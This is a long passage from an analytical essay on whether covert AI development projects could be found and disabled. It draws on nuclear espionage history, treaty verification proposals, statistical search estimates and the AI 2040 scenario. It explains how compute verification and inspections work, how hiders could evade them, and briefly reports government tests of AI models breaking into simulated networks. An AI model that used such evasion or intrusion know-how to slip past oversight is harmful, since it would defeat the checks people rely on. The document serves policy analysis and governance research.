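Other agents supplied plant designs for the uranium works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and information about a reactor in Canada. One handed over 162 micrograms of enriched uranium. In all, Soviet intelligence received about 10,000 pages of technical material. The Soviet programme's leaders had reason to think they would be executed if the first test failed. The design of the plutonium bomb came from two different spies, which helped to convince them that it was not American disinformation. American analysts had no such check on Curveball's story about Iraq.

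The Manhattan Project was vulnerable partly because it needed scarce specialists in a hurry and could not be choosy about whom it hired. Several agencies also shared responsibility for catching spies. The British and Americans did not identify Fuchs until 1949, when they matched details in decrypted KGB messages to his career.

Germany had as much reason as the Soviet Union to look for an Allied bomb, but seems never to have learned how far the work had got. When German physicists in British custody heard about Hiroshima, some at first refused to believe it. Soviet intelligence did better largely because some of the project's scientists sympathised with the Soviet Union, while hardly any would have helped the Nazis.

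A disabling actor can't count on sympathisers in every AI project either. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that future AI spies might act out of nationalism, for money, or because they believe research should be open. The last motive would be little help to an actor trying to shut the research down. A researcher who thought their own project might kill everyone would be a more promising recruit, but such people are probably least common in the most reckless projects.

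### What Flerov inferred from silence

The Soviet Union also got one clue without a spy. In 1940 Georgy Flerov, a young physicist, had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and noticed that the leading American specialists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin that April to urge a Soviet effort.

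Flerov was right. Fission had been one of the most exciting subjects in physics, and a small group of well-known people had been publishing on it rapidly, so their silence needed an explanation. War work on radar and other weapons could have explained some of it, but probably not a whole field's silence. Still, Flerov could not work out from the missing papers how large the project was or where to find it, and the laboratory at Los Alamos did not open until 1943. Moscow had also been warned before his letter, because Soviet intelligence had obtained British reports on a uranium bomb in 1941.

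The same inference would be much weaker for AI. Leading companies already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons, so a laboratory that publishes nothing about how it trains its models is behaving normally. An analyst could instead look for individual researchers who disappear from the literature, but many people stop publishing because they join a company, change fields or have children.

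To see how noisy this evidence might be, suppose 300 of 10,000 active AI researchers join a secret project and stop publishing. If 30% of the others also stop that year, 3,210 people will have gone silent, and only 9% of them will be in the project. An analyst would do better to look for a group that had something else in common. If forty specialists in training large models stopped publishing within a few months and moved to the same city, that would be hard to explain as coincidence, though they might only have joined a new company. Searching publication records would miss a project that recruited only people who had never published.

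Hiring can reveal a project too. Henry Gomberg noticed Israel's surplus of nuclear trainees, and an analyst might similarly notice a government institute that recruits experts in distributed training and liquid cooling but has no known computers. Gomberg could compare the number of trainees with a short list of declared reactors, but thousands of organisations, including banks and universities, hire people with AI skills. Missing papers and unusual hiring are therefore more useful for choosing which organisations to investigate than for proving what they do.

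### How many people would know

Hundreds of people usually work on a frontier model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft staff), 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The lists probably leave out many others who could expose a hidden cluster, such as builders, maintenance workers, guards, chip and energy suppliers, and the staff who handle contracts and payments. Avoiding one method of detection can also bring in more people, such as the staff of the specialist firms needed to build a data centre under the sea.

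The number of people matters less than how likely each of them is to talk. Biopreparat employed several thousand specialists for about 16 years before Pasechnik defected. If the average was 4,000, that is one such defection in 64,000 person-years. At the same rate, an AI project with 300 people would have about a 0.5% chance each year of a well-placed member defecting. If each person instead had a 1 in 200 chance of talking each year, the project's annual chance of exposure would be 78%.

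AI projects in open societies are probably closer to the higher figure. Their staff change employers often, travel freely and talk to journalists, none of which was easy for a Soviet weapons scientist. A state determined to hide a project could choose loyal people, watch them closely and tell most of them very little. It could also employ fewer people by using AI to do more of the research.

Money might make insiders more willing to talk. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines it collects with their help, and it awarded about $600 million in 2023. Large rewards could also attract people with invented stories. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests reducing this risk by paying only for allegations that investigators can confirm.

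Someone outside the project can also be a useful source. In October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board then opened an investigation. The officials' conclusion is an allegation, and it doesn't establish that anyone passed on secrets. But a source near a major chip supplier could be well placed to learn who was buying its chips, including customers who never appear in public records.

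### What inspectors could learn with permission

Proposals for AI treaties would give inspectors access that a spy would struggle to get. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, describes six "layers" of verification. Each is meant to detect violations even if the others fail. The proposal covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

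| Layer | What it could reveal | Whether it needs the other side's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which programs and models the chips ran | Yes, and the owner may have to replace insecure chips |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Yes, inside the data centre |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Yes, inside the data centre |
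| Whistleblower programmes | Hidden sites, false declarations, tampering with equipment | Partly, since regular private meetings with staff need it |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Yes |
| National intelligence | Potentially any of these | No |

The layer based on sensors would work rather like an audit. The owner declares what it computed, and inspectors repeat a sample of that work on computers they trust, to check the results. They also estimate the site's total computing from measurements such as power consumption. If the declared work accounts for only 70% of that total, the owner has to explain the rest. This could expose a secret project inside a known data centre, which satellite images could not do.

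States would not want inspectors to read their military or commercial secrets, so Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a way to check the work without revealing it. As the chips run, the system produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that does not disclose the data but can later show whether it has been changed. The owner then supplies the data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data matches the commitment, test whether the work followed the rules, and release only the result.

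Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that evaders could probably get around the technical layers of verification until engineers solve a long list of problems.

The layers that rely on people could start sooner. A company would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building secured by the inspectors, where the employees could privately check the company's declarations against what they knew. If every visit lasted the same amount of time, the employer could not tell from its length who had reported something.

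The two proposals disagree about how far to rely on such testimony. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats whistleblower programmes and interviews as complete layers of verification, although it calls their effectiveness unclear. Harack and colleagues consider evidence from staff too unreliable to be a treaty's main support, and would use it alongside technical checks. The Soviet record favours their caution. So does Iraq's, where inspectors could question the staff at Al Hakam but needed trade records to disprove the cover story. However, neither country gave employees both regular private meetings with inspectors and protection if they talked.

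### Searching without permission

A disabling actor could fully use only one of the six layers, national intelligence. According to Harack and colleagues, satellites and other methods that need no consent can show the "broad shape" of what another state is doing, including its investments in computing and power, but are of limited use for checking computations. Spies and hackers can discover important secrets, but are unlikely to provide reliable, continuing access to everything that runs in a rival's data centres.

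A disabling actor doesn't need that much detail, since it only has to know which sites contain dangerous projects. It may also be willing to bribe, steal and hack, which a treaty body can't do. But one hacked network or well-placed spy usually exposes only one organisation, so the actor would need a similar source in every organisation that might be hiding a project. It would also have to protect those sources until it was ready to strike.

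Treaty inspectors also start with the owner's declarations, which they can try to disprove. If a state has declared 40 data centres, a technician who reports a 41st has exposed a violation. Without declarations, a searcher who hears of the same data centre still has to find out what it is for.

A state's refusal to give a disabling actor access is hardly evidence of a hidden project, because any state would keep out a rival that might destroy its data centres.

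## Whether advanced AI would favour the searcher or the hider

The searches described so far relied on people and the tools of their time. Defenders of pivotal acts can object that the disabling actor would be the first to hold a safe AGI, perhaps one far more capable than any system today. The mistakes of American analysts in 1960 or 1991 may therefore be a poor guide to how well that actor would search.

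This reply has some merit, because agencies have several times failed by making poor use of information they already held, such as the early reports on Dimona and the tanker trucks at Iraqi depots in 2002. An AI given every report and a record of how often each site had been photographed would probably have done better in both cases. But it could not have identified the reactor at al-Kibar from pictures that showed only a plain, box-shaped building, and it would have had very little information about Biopreparat.

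### What AI can already do for a searcher

A searcher would want an advanced AI to read satellite images, combine records, break into networks and draw conclusions about people. There is some evidence on how well current systems do each of these tasks.

Conventional image-recognition models learn from labelled pictures, and nobody has many labelled pictures of disguised data centres. *Remote Sensing Image Intelligent Interpretation with the Language-Centered Perspective* (2025), a survey, argues that models built around language adapt better to unfamiliar scenes. If so, an analyst might describe an unusual site in words instead of supplying thousands of examples. In the earlier example of a program sorting 100,000 industrial buildings, a more accurate model that cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would also leave analysts about ten innocent buildings to check instead of 1,000. *Artificial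 Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) reports that early work combining thermal images with AI is promising, but that automatic detection of nuclear sites remains difficult because owners deliberately obscure them.

AI can also compare far more records than a team of people could. NTI's *Signals in the Noise* describes using machine learning on public trade data to find illegal nuclear purchases. The project found that these tools could make analysis much faster and better, but that trade patterns differ between regions and some places publish much less data than others. American agencies already use software to go through video, audio and text in bulk, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. For AI projects, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests also looking at documents from firms that supply data centres with specialised parts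 other than chips.

The organisation that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, combining vibrations in the ground, sound and traces of radioactivity. It can train its models on well over a thousand past underground tests, but a searcher looking for covert AI projects has few, if any, confirmed examples.

Independent tests show that AI models are rapidly getting better at breaking into networks. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models on two simulated networks. In May 2026 it reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed both, succeeding in six of ten attempts on one and three of ten on the other, which no model had completed before. But the networks had no active defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. For these reasons, AISI had said the previous month that it could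 not tell whether an earlier version would succeed against well-defended systems. A disabling actor would want to avoid setting off alarms, because a single one could warn the owner of a secret project.

In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, thinks AI could help intelligence officers persuade potential informants, many of whom have mixed feelings about their work on AI. It might also help officers judge whether informants are honest. He cites a model that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, but expects it to do worse in the field. The article appeared in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, though the views are his own.

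Even a lie-detection test that was right 98% of the time would accept more liars than honest informants if honest informants were rare enough. Suppose that 1,000 people offer information about secret AI projects and only ten are telling the truth. If the test were 98% accurate for both groups, it would accept about ten honest informants and twenty liars. About two-thirds of the accepted stories would still be false, down from 99% before the test. The test also wouldn't catch someone who was sincere but mistaken.

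### The same tools in the hider's hands

A hider could use AI to find and fix flaws in its own networks, fake records and watch its staff. Mulligan expects that cameras, small drones and software that recognises faces and patterns of movement will make it much harder for an intelligence officer to meet an informant unnoticed. This favours the hider if it is a state, because a state controls the streets where the meeting has to take place.

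AI also makes it easier to invent an informant. Fabricators such as Curveball, who misled American intelligence without AI, have always needed a good memory and some talent for storytelling. Mulligan warns that a language model can now supply a consistent life story and an endless series of plausible reports, while other models produce photographs and documents to support them.

Mulligan gives another example in which a state produces ten fake phone calls for every real one of interest to foreign intelligence. If nobody can tell them apart, only one intercepted call in eleven is genuine, and the interceptions may do more harm than good. Geist and Blumenthal had already judged in *Military Deception* (2019) that "technologies of misdirection are winning". *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, a 2021 Australian defence paper, likewise described AI as excellent at finding things in clutter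 but easy to fool. Both works discuss much weaker systems than today's, so they are only modest evidence about what deception an advanced AI could see through.

The contest would be unequal because the reply assumes that the disabling actor has the better AI. Forged records, such as a fake invoice for a warehouse, also can't eliminate the 150 megawatts of heat that a large site gives off. False records would therefore matter most for small sites, where satellites are least useful and a searcher has to rely on documents and informants.

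### Why human sources may become more valuable

Mulligan's main conclusion is that AI will raise the value of human sources. His first argument is that technical collection gives no state much advantage over its rivals once they are all good at it. Anyone can already buy sharp satellite images, and AI will make them cheap to analyse. He compares this to betting on horses. In the 1980s, gamblers who used statistics made enormous profits at other people's expense, but now every serious gambler has a statistical model, and the remaining advantage increasingly comes from human judgement.

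This argument matters less to a disabling actor than to an ordinary intelligence service. An actor trying to find every AI project doesn't need to know more than its rivals do. Cheap and accurate image analysis would help it just as much if everyone else had the same software.

His second argument, about noise, applies more directly. In the example of the fake phone calls, an insider might know which calls were real even if they didn't know what anyone said, and the interceptions would supply the content. He adds that officers and informants can still trust a meeting in person, or a package left at an agreed hiding place, when voices and videos are easy to fake.

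But human sources could become more valuable because they are scarcer. Mulligan says his argument about advantage would hold even if the total amount of intelligence from human sources fell, and he expects officers' work in the field to get harder. A disabling actor might therefore have to rely more on informants while finding it harder to recruit them and check their stories.

### Allison and Herzog's model of the race

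David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who study nuclear weapons policy, built a mathematical model of a similar race. In their model, AI helps states to develop nuclear weapons in secret and also helps others to detect them. It gives the hider's technology a score, P, and the searcher's a score, D. These scores have no units, and only the gap between them matters:

Gap = P − D

They start the hider at 20 and the searcher at 50 in 2025, so the gap is −30. The hider's score then follows a logistic curve, which rises quickly and levels off, in this case at 120:

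P after *t* years = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−*gt*))

The growth rate *g* is 0.23, 0.33 or 1.19, depending on how fast AI improves. The searcher's score rises in steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, because Allison and Herzog think governments mostly improve detection after a crisis. They also test a crash programme that adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6.

Another logistic function turns the gap into a chance of detection:

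Chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

The 0.1 is a minimum, reflecting the assumption that any secret programme has some chance of being found. The chance of being found falls steeply where the two sides are nearly equal, from 98% when the hider is 10 points behind to 12% when it is 10 points ahead. The crash programme makes this fall steeper by raising 0.4 to 0.6.

Finally, the simulations assume 0.05 secret attempts a year to build a weapon, multiply this rate by the chance of missing an attempt, and add up the results over ten years. In some simulations, a large lead for the hider tempts more states to try, which can raise the rate to four times its starting value. The table gives the chance that at least one attempt goes undetected in ten years.

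| Growth of the hider's technology | Ordinary detection | Crash programme | Ordinary detection, more states tempted | Crash programme, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (doubles in 36 months) | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Medium (25 months) | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Fast (7 months) | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Their main result is that heavy investment in detection works well if AI improves slowly but does little if it improves fast. In their formulas, with ordinary detection and fast growth, the hider overtakes the searcher after about 13 months, and the crash programme delays this by only about four months. They conclude that if AI improves fast, governments would do better to restrict the technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

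The article has some errors. It first prints the detection formula with the sign reversed, which would make detection more likely as the hider pulled ahead and give today's searchers about a 1 in 160,000 chance of success. This is probably a misprint, because the published results fit the version given above. The article also says that equal scores give a 50% chance of detection, but with the 10% minimum the chance is 55%. More seriously, Allison and Herzog write that raising the minimum from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fast scenarios. By their own formula, it would reduce the expected number of missed attempts by only about 6%.

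Some of the assumptions are also hard to reconcile with the historical record. Allison and Herzog chose the slope of 0.4 to match the IAEA's aim of a 90% chance of detecting significant diversions of nuclear material. But at the starting gap of −30, the formula gives a chance of detection above 99.999%, which is far better than searchers managed with Syria's reactor, which took them six years to identify. To support their rate of attempts, Allison and Herzog count the secret programmes that outsiders have discovered since 1991, but the true rate could be higher because this count omits any programmes that remain undiscovered.

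The fast scenario also depends on giving the hider a ceiling of 120 while the searcher never gets above 59, or 82 with the crash programme. The reply from superior AI assumes instead that the searcher improves fastest. If the two growth patterns are swapped but the starting scores stay the same, the chance of a missed attempt in ten years falls below one in 100,000. The model can therefore show which assumptions lead to which result, and that a large investment in detection may come too late, but it can't settle who would win. In an online version, *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility* (2025), Allison and Herzog call the model "a conceptual framework, not a forecast".

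### What better analysis cannot supply

However capable an AI is, it needs evidence that differs between a site with a secret project and one without. The rule for updating a belief makes this precise:

Odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence if there is a project ÷ chance of it if there is none)

Suppose that one in 1,000 guarded sites contains a covert AI project, and that all 1,000 look the same in every image and record a searcher has. The evidence is then equally likely whether or not a given site contains the project, so the chance for each site stays at one in 1,000. Even a perfect reasoner could not pick out the right site any better than an ordinary analyst. Sensors that detect underground construction can leave a searcher in roughly this position. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that these sensors may not, on their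 own, distinguish a data centre from other underground structures.

A better AI also can't recover some evidence that wasn't collected at the time, such as satellite photographs of a building's open foundations. The disabling actor would acquire its superior AI only at the end of the race, when a careful rival might already have finished building and bought its chips.

An AI cannot remotely break into a computer that has no connection to a network it can reach. Mulligan expects that only human sources will be able to obtain information on such isolated systems or on the intentions of foreign leaders. Disconnecting a project doesn't hide its electricity use, deliveries or staff, so a large project might still be easy to find. A small one that had owned its chips for years would give a searcher much less evidence.

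A defender can answer that a superior AI would collect new evidence as well as analyse the old. It could direct satellites, recruit informants, or send in drones like the centimetre-long ones that Mulligan imagines following someone into a building. This reply is stronger than an appeal to intelligence alone, but collecting evidence takes time and physical access, and any attempt that the owner notices reveals the search. Thinking faster would not make a frightened technician decide to talk. An AI might still invent a new way of sensing computers, though the record of past searches gives no reason to expect it.

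## Estimating how much has been missed

A searcher, however good its AI, must eventually stop looking and decide whether its list of projects is complete enough to act on. Statisticians have several ways to estimate what a list leaves out, but all of them assume that the missing projects resemble the known ones in some way, which anyone hiding a project tries to prevent.

### Known gaps and unknown unknowns

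A known gap is a question that a searcher has asked but can't answer. The IAEA knows that Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, but not exactly where it is. Epoch AI knows that its map leaves out roughly half of the world's AI computing power. Both can describe what is missing and assign someone to find it.

An unknown unknown is something the searcher hasn't thought to ask about. Before the 1991 war, no American planner asked where Iraq kept its calutrons, because nobody expected it to have any. Donald Rumsfeld, then the American defence secretary, made the term famous in February 2002 when he answered a reporter's question about the lack of evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons.

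Searchers can discover that they have missed some computing power, and estimate how much, by comparing the number of chips made with the number they have located. This does not work for chips from a factory they have never heard of.

A government also needs to know what share of AI projects its searches usually find. After DeepSeek's success surprised American officials, *Wuhan's AI Development*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concluded that neither Washington nor its partners had a dependable way to follow AI development in China. Without one, a government can't say what share of Chinese projects it would usually notice, even among those that aren't hiding, so it would have to guess the detection rates used in the following calculations.

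### The chance of finding all of them

Suppose that 20 covert projects exist and a searcher has a 95% chance of finding each. If each search succeeds or fails independently, the chance of finding all 20 is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%.

Real searches are correlated, because the searcher uses the same satellites, the same kinds of informant and the same idea of what a project looks like. Suppose there is a 90% chance that its methods suit the way owners are hiding their projects, in which case it has a 99% chance of finding each one. Otherwise it has only a 59% chance. The average is still 95%, but the chance of a full list changes:

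Chance of finding all 20 = 0.9 × 0.99^20 + 0.1 × 0.59^20 ≈ 74%

Correlation has doubled the chance of complete success but also made large failures more likely. The chance of missing five or more projects is about 0.3% with independent searches and nearly 10% with correlated ones. The searcher would get no warning of such a failure, because a list of 12 projects looks the same whether the true number is 12 or 20.

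The searcher also needs evidence for its detection rate. If each detection is independent of the others, a 95% chance of finding all 20 projects requires about a 99.7% chance of finding each one. The searcher could test its rate by building dummy sites and asking analysts who had not been told about them to search. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate was that high, the analysts would have to find nearly 1,200 dummy sites in a row. Even then, the test would cover only the disguises that the testers had thought of.

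### What an empty search is worth

A search that finds nothing is still evidence, and Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief, gives its weight. Let *p* be the chance, before the search, that a region contains a covert project, and *d* the chance that the search would find one if it were there. If the search finds nothing:

Chance that a project is there = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

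Suppose a searcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a covert project exists. If the search had an 80% chance of detecting such a project, finding nothing lowers that estimate to about 8%. If the search had a 20% chance, the estimate falls only to about 26%.

The value of a second empty search depends on why the first might have missed a project. If the 20% chance of a miss came from bad luck, such as cloud over the site, a second search on a clear day lowers the suspicion from 8% to under 2%. But if the method would always find four out of five possible projects and could never distinguish the fifth's building from a warehouse, any number of repeat searches would leave the suspicion at 8%.

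Finding nothing should never raise the suspicion that a covert project exists, since a search is at least as likely to find nothing when there is no project as when there is one. American analysts broke this rule before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they treated missing evidence as a sign of deception.

Small remaining doubts also add up. If a searcher has examined 200 regions and still sees a 0.5% chance that each one hides a program, the chance that all 200 are clear is 0.995 to the 200th power, or about 37%, assuming the doubts are independent. The government should therefore expect to have missed something, even if the analyst for each region can honestly report that it is almost certainly empty.

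### Comparing two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method is called capture–recapture, and a searcher could apply it to two lists of sites from different sources.

Suppose that satellite analysts list 40 AI sites and that electricity records produce a list of 30, with 24 sites on both. The electricity records include 24 of the 40 sites that satellites found, or 60%. If they include 60% of all sites, then their 30 sites imply a total of 50:

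Estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

The two lists together contain 46 different sites, so the searcher would conclude that about four are missing. With a standard formula for random error, the 95% range extends to about 55 sites in total. The method is attractive because it estimates how many sites are missing without anyone having to find them.

Now suppose that owners have built ten more sites to escape both sources, perhaps with indoor cooling and their own power supply. Neither list changes, so the estimate is still 50 and the range still ends at about 55. But the true number is now 60, and 14 sites are missing from both lists instead of four.

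The calculation assumes that the two lists are independent and that every site has some chance of appearing on each. Lists of data centres could easily violate the first assumption too. If both sets of analysts get their leads from the same newspapers, the sites those newspapers cover will appear on both lists, making the overlap too large and the estimate too low. With 28 shared sites instead of 24, the estimate falls to 43. If the sources tend to find different kinds of site, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. With 15 shared sites, it would be 80.

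With three or more lists, statisticians can measure some of the dependence between sources and correct for it, but they still need an assumption about the sites that appear on none of the lists. The method can therefore estimate how many ordinary sites a searcher has missed through bad luck or lack of effort, and Epoch AI's map probably leaves out many of these. It is less reliable for sites built to escape detection, which are the greater worry for an actor trying to disable AI programs.

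### How many innocent sites to accept

Suppose that 10,000 industrial sites include five covert AI projects, and that a test flags 95% of the projects and 1% of the other sites. It will flag about 105 sites, of which about five are real projects. Although the test sounds accurate, a flagged site has less than a 5% chance of being a covert project.

The searcher could run a second test of the same quality whose errors are independent of the first's. The searcher would then have to decide whether to keep only the sites that both tests flag or every site that either one flags.

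| Rule | Real projects flagged, on average | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that all five projects are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 4.75 | 100 | 77% |
| Both tests must flag the site | 4.5 | 1 | 60% |
| Either test may flag the site | 4.99 | 199 | 99% |

If a site is listed only when both tests flag it, nearly all the false alarms disappear, but the list is considerably less likely to include every project. If either test is enough, the list will almost certainly include all five projects, but it will have about 204 sites, most of them factories and warehouses. Inspectors could check them all in a few months. Bombing them all would mean about 199 mistaken attacks like the one on the al-Shifa medicine factory.

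### Programmes missing from the record

Detection rates estimated from history make detection look faster than it is, because the historical record leaves out every programme that nobody has discovered.

If 100 secret programmes started in the same year, each with a constant chance of discovery and an average time to discovery of ten years, outsiders would have found about 63 of them after ten years. The average detection lag for those 63 would be 4.2 years, less than half the true average of ten, because it leaves out the 37 programmes not yet found.

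The estimate from the eight weapons programmes described earlier has the same problem. They stayed hidden for about 42 years in total, which gives a discovery rate of 8 ÷ 42, or about 19% a year. If two more programmes each ran for 20 years undiscovered, they would add 40 years and no discoveries, lowering the rate to about 10%. Nobody can say whether any such programmes existed.

Some omissions from the historical record make searchers look worse than they are. A government that spots a programme early may stop it through private diplomacy and never tell anyone. If historians knew of these quick successes, the average detection time would be shorter. But a disabling actor needs to find even the hardest case, so the undiscovered programmes matter more to it than the quick successes do.

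### The hidden chips in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has made the most detailed public estimate of what a search for AI projects would miss. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 with a supplement on covert projects, describes what the group thinks governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit.

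In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, gives its estimate that inspectors would locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC.

In one branch of the scenario, a covert Chinese project keeps about 500,000 H100e. That would be 0.25% of the world stock, which the scenario projects to be around 200 million by the start of 2029.

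The 500,000 is an assumption for one storyline, and the supplement's estimate is mostly higher. The supplement considers a well-run Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, against a competent American effort to stop it. It gives an 80% chance that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. That is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e out of a world stock of 200 million. One reader put the median at 1.5 million, three times the figure in the story, and an author replied that this did not allow for later detection. Alexander's missing 1.5% would be 3 million if it refers to the world's chips, but he also applies that percentage to China's chips alone, which would make the number much smaller.

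The AI Futures Project expects the hidden project to be very slow. One reader of its scenario calculated that the hidden project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, and was baffled that it would need more than ten years to do what the leading companies had been about to do in one, especially as the plan requires companies to publish their research, which the project could copy. An author replied that computing power is a key driver of progress. About half of the 200 million H100e would be used for AI research, and the hidden project would have 1/200 as much computing power as that.

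A rough calculation, much simpler than the authors' own model, shows how much depends on that link between computing power and progress:

Years needed = years at the frontier × (frontier computing ÷ hidden computing)^*a*

If progress were proportional to computing power, *a* would be 1, and one year's work at the frontier would take the hidden project 200 years. If *a* is 0.5, it takes 14 years, which matches the scenario. If *a* is 0.3, it takes about five. If *a* is 0.5 but the project has 1.5 million H100e instead of 500,000, it takes about eight. Nobody has measured *a* for AI systems that do most of their own research, so the claim that a hidden project would need over a decade is much less certain than the chip count.

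### The chance of detecting such a project

The authors think it very likely that someone would detect a project of this size, though they are less sure of this than of their other conclusions. Physical calculations partly support their view. At the ratio of computing to power at OpenAI's Abilene site, 500,000 H100e would need about 400 megawatts of IT power. To keep every site below 10 megawatts, the owner would have to run at least 40 sites for years, although newer chips would reduce that number.

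To win, a covert project must both stay undetected and progress fast enough. The scenario also puts the chance of this at "less than 10%", according to a reader who quoted it under a post by the AI Futures Project. This figure doesn't show how likely detection is. A 30% chance of staying hidden and a 30% chance of being fast enough would give 9%, but so would a 90% chance of staying hidden and a 10% chance of being fast enough. A disabling actor would probably find the project in the first case and miss it in the second.

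One author wrote that by 2040 everyone in the scenario is very confident that no covert project exists, because of better technology such as lie detectors and methods of auditing AI systems without exposing private data. In another comment, the authors estimate about a two-thirds chance that such lie detectors will exist if AI development pauses at the level of top human experts, and add that the case for the plan doesn't depend on them. That may be true, but without lie detectors, the confidence about covert projects in 2040 would need another basis.

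According to a commenter in the same discussion, the plan aims for 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of computing power. Inspectors could reach a figure like this for declared chips by checking a random sample, but they can't sample chips that aren't on any list. Even if the figure covered every chip in the world, the unverified 0.1% of 200 million H100e would be 200,000 H100e.

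All these estimates assume both governments are cooperating, so a disabling actor working alone should expect to miss more than the scenario's inspectors do. The authors had different intuitions about covert projects and list the subject among those that most need further research.

Readers also disagreed about whether a state would try to run a secret project. One expected the United States and China to be too frightened of AI to run one after signing such a deal. Another replied that each could still gain power by going slightly beyond the agreed limit. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China might sign the deal and cheat even with little hope of winning, because the deal would slow the United States anyway. If so, searchers should start out more suspicious that a secret project exists.

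### Whether a small surviving project matters

A searcher can safely miss a project that is too weak to do harm. AI 2040 relies more on keeping hidden projects weak than on detecting them. Its plan lets monitored projects keep adding chips, so a hidden one falls further and further behind.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement gave two other reasons not to fear a small surviving project. Chips probably wear out after about five years, so a project that needs 14 years would have to replace its chips at least twice while every chip factory was being watched. And unless a superintelligence could make invincible weapons in a basement, its owner would have to build robots, factories and drones before it could dominate anyone, and other states would probably notice and bomb them.

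The most serious objection is that someone might discover a much more efficient way to build AI. One reader compared the hidden chips with the human brain, which by a common but very uncertain estimate does about as many operations per second as one H100. By that estimate, even 500,000 H100e could match half a million brains, so the hidden project may already have enough hardware and lack only the right algorithm. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects people experimenting with small models to find such an algorithm and publish their results. He thinks tens of thousands of actors could then train a superintelligence from scratch.

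*AI 2040* describes a scenario in which a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on continual learning, meaning an AI that keeps learning on the job from small amounts of data. The scenario says this would be "a huge gift" to any covert project, and the American and Chinese presidents eventually agree to ban the technique. But because the plan makes research public, a hidden project would have read the first results before the ban. The ban would stop law-abiding companies from developing the idea, so anyone who ignored the ban would face less competition.

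One commenter proposed restricting what AI researchers may publish. Another pointed out that this would do little to stop the most likely culprits. If American and Chinese officials were stationed in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any breakthrough, and either could then use it in secret. Restricting publication would help more against private groups and smaller states.

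The paper's main answer is that breakthroughs of this kind are rare. In the past, few large improvements have worked with much less computing power than the leading developers use, and a commenter who shares this view says that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. This is a reasonable basis for expecting no breakthrough in a given year, but it is weaker support for a plan that has to last more than ten years, with far more capable AI systems doing research for most of that time. If the chance of a breakthrough were 3% each year, the chance of at least one in 14 years would be about 35%.

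Cheaper hardware could have a similar effect. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog expects that in the early 2030s analogue computers, which use physical processes to do arithmetic, will run models as large as today's best on about 20 watts. The reader gives no evidence that laboratory examples will scale up, and running a model takes much less computing than training one. But a searcher looking for GPUs would probably overlook such a machine.

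A breakthrough would also make a project harder to catch by shortening the time it has to stay hidden. The table shows the chance that a project finishes before anyone finds it, for several annual probabilities of discovery.

| Time the project needs | 5% chance of discovery a year | 10% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 49% | 23% | 4% |
| 5 years | 77% | 59% | 33% |
| 2 years | 90% | 81% | 64% |

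If the chance of detection is 20% a year, close to the historical rate before any correction for undiscovered programmes, a project that needs 14 years will almost certainly fail, but one that needs two will probably succeed. Optimism about detection therefore depends on the view that a hidden project would be slow, and a single discovery could undermine both. Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A*, accepts that no such deal can work once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, because "anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers".

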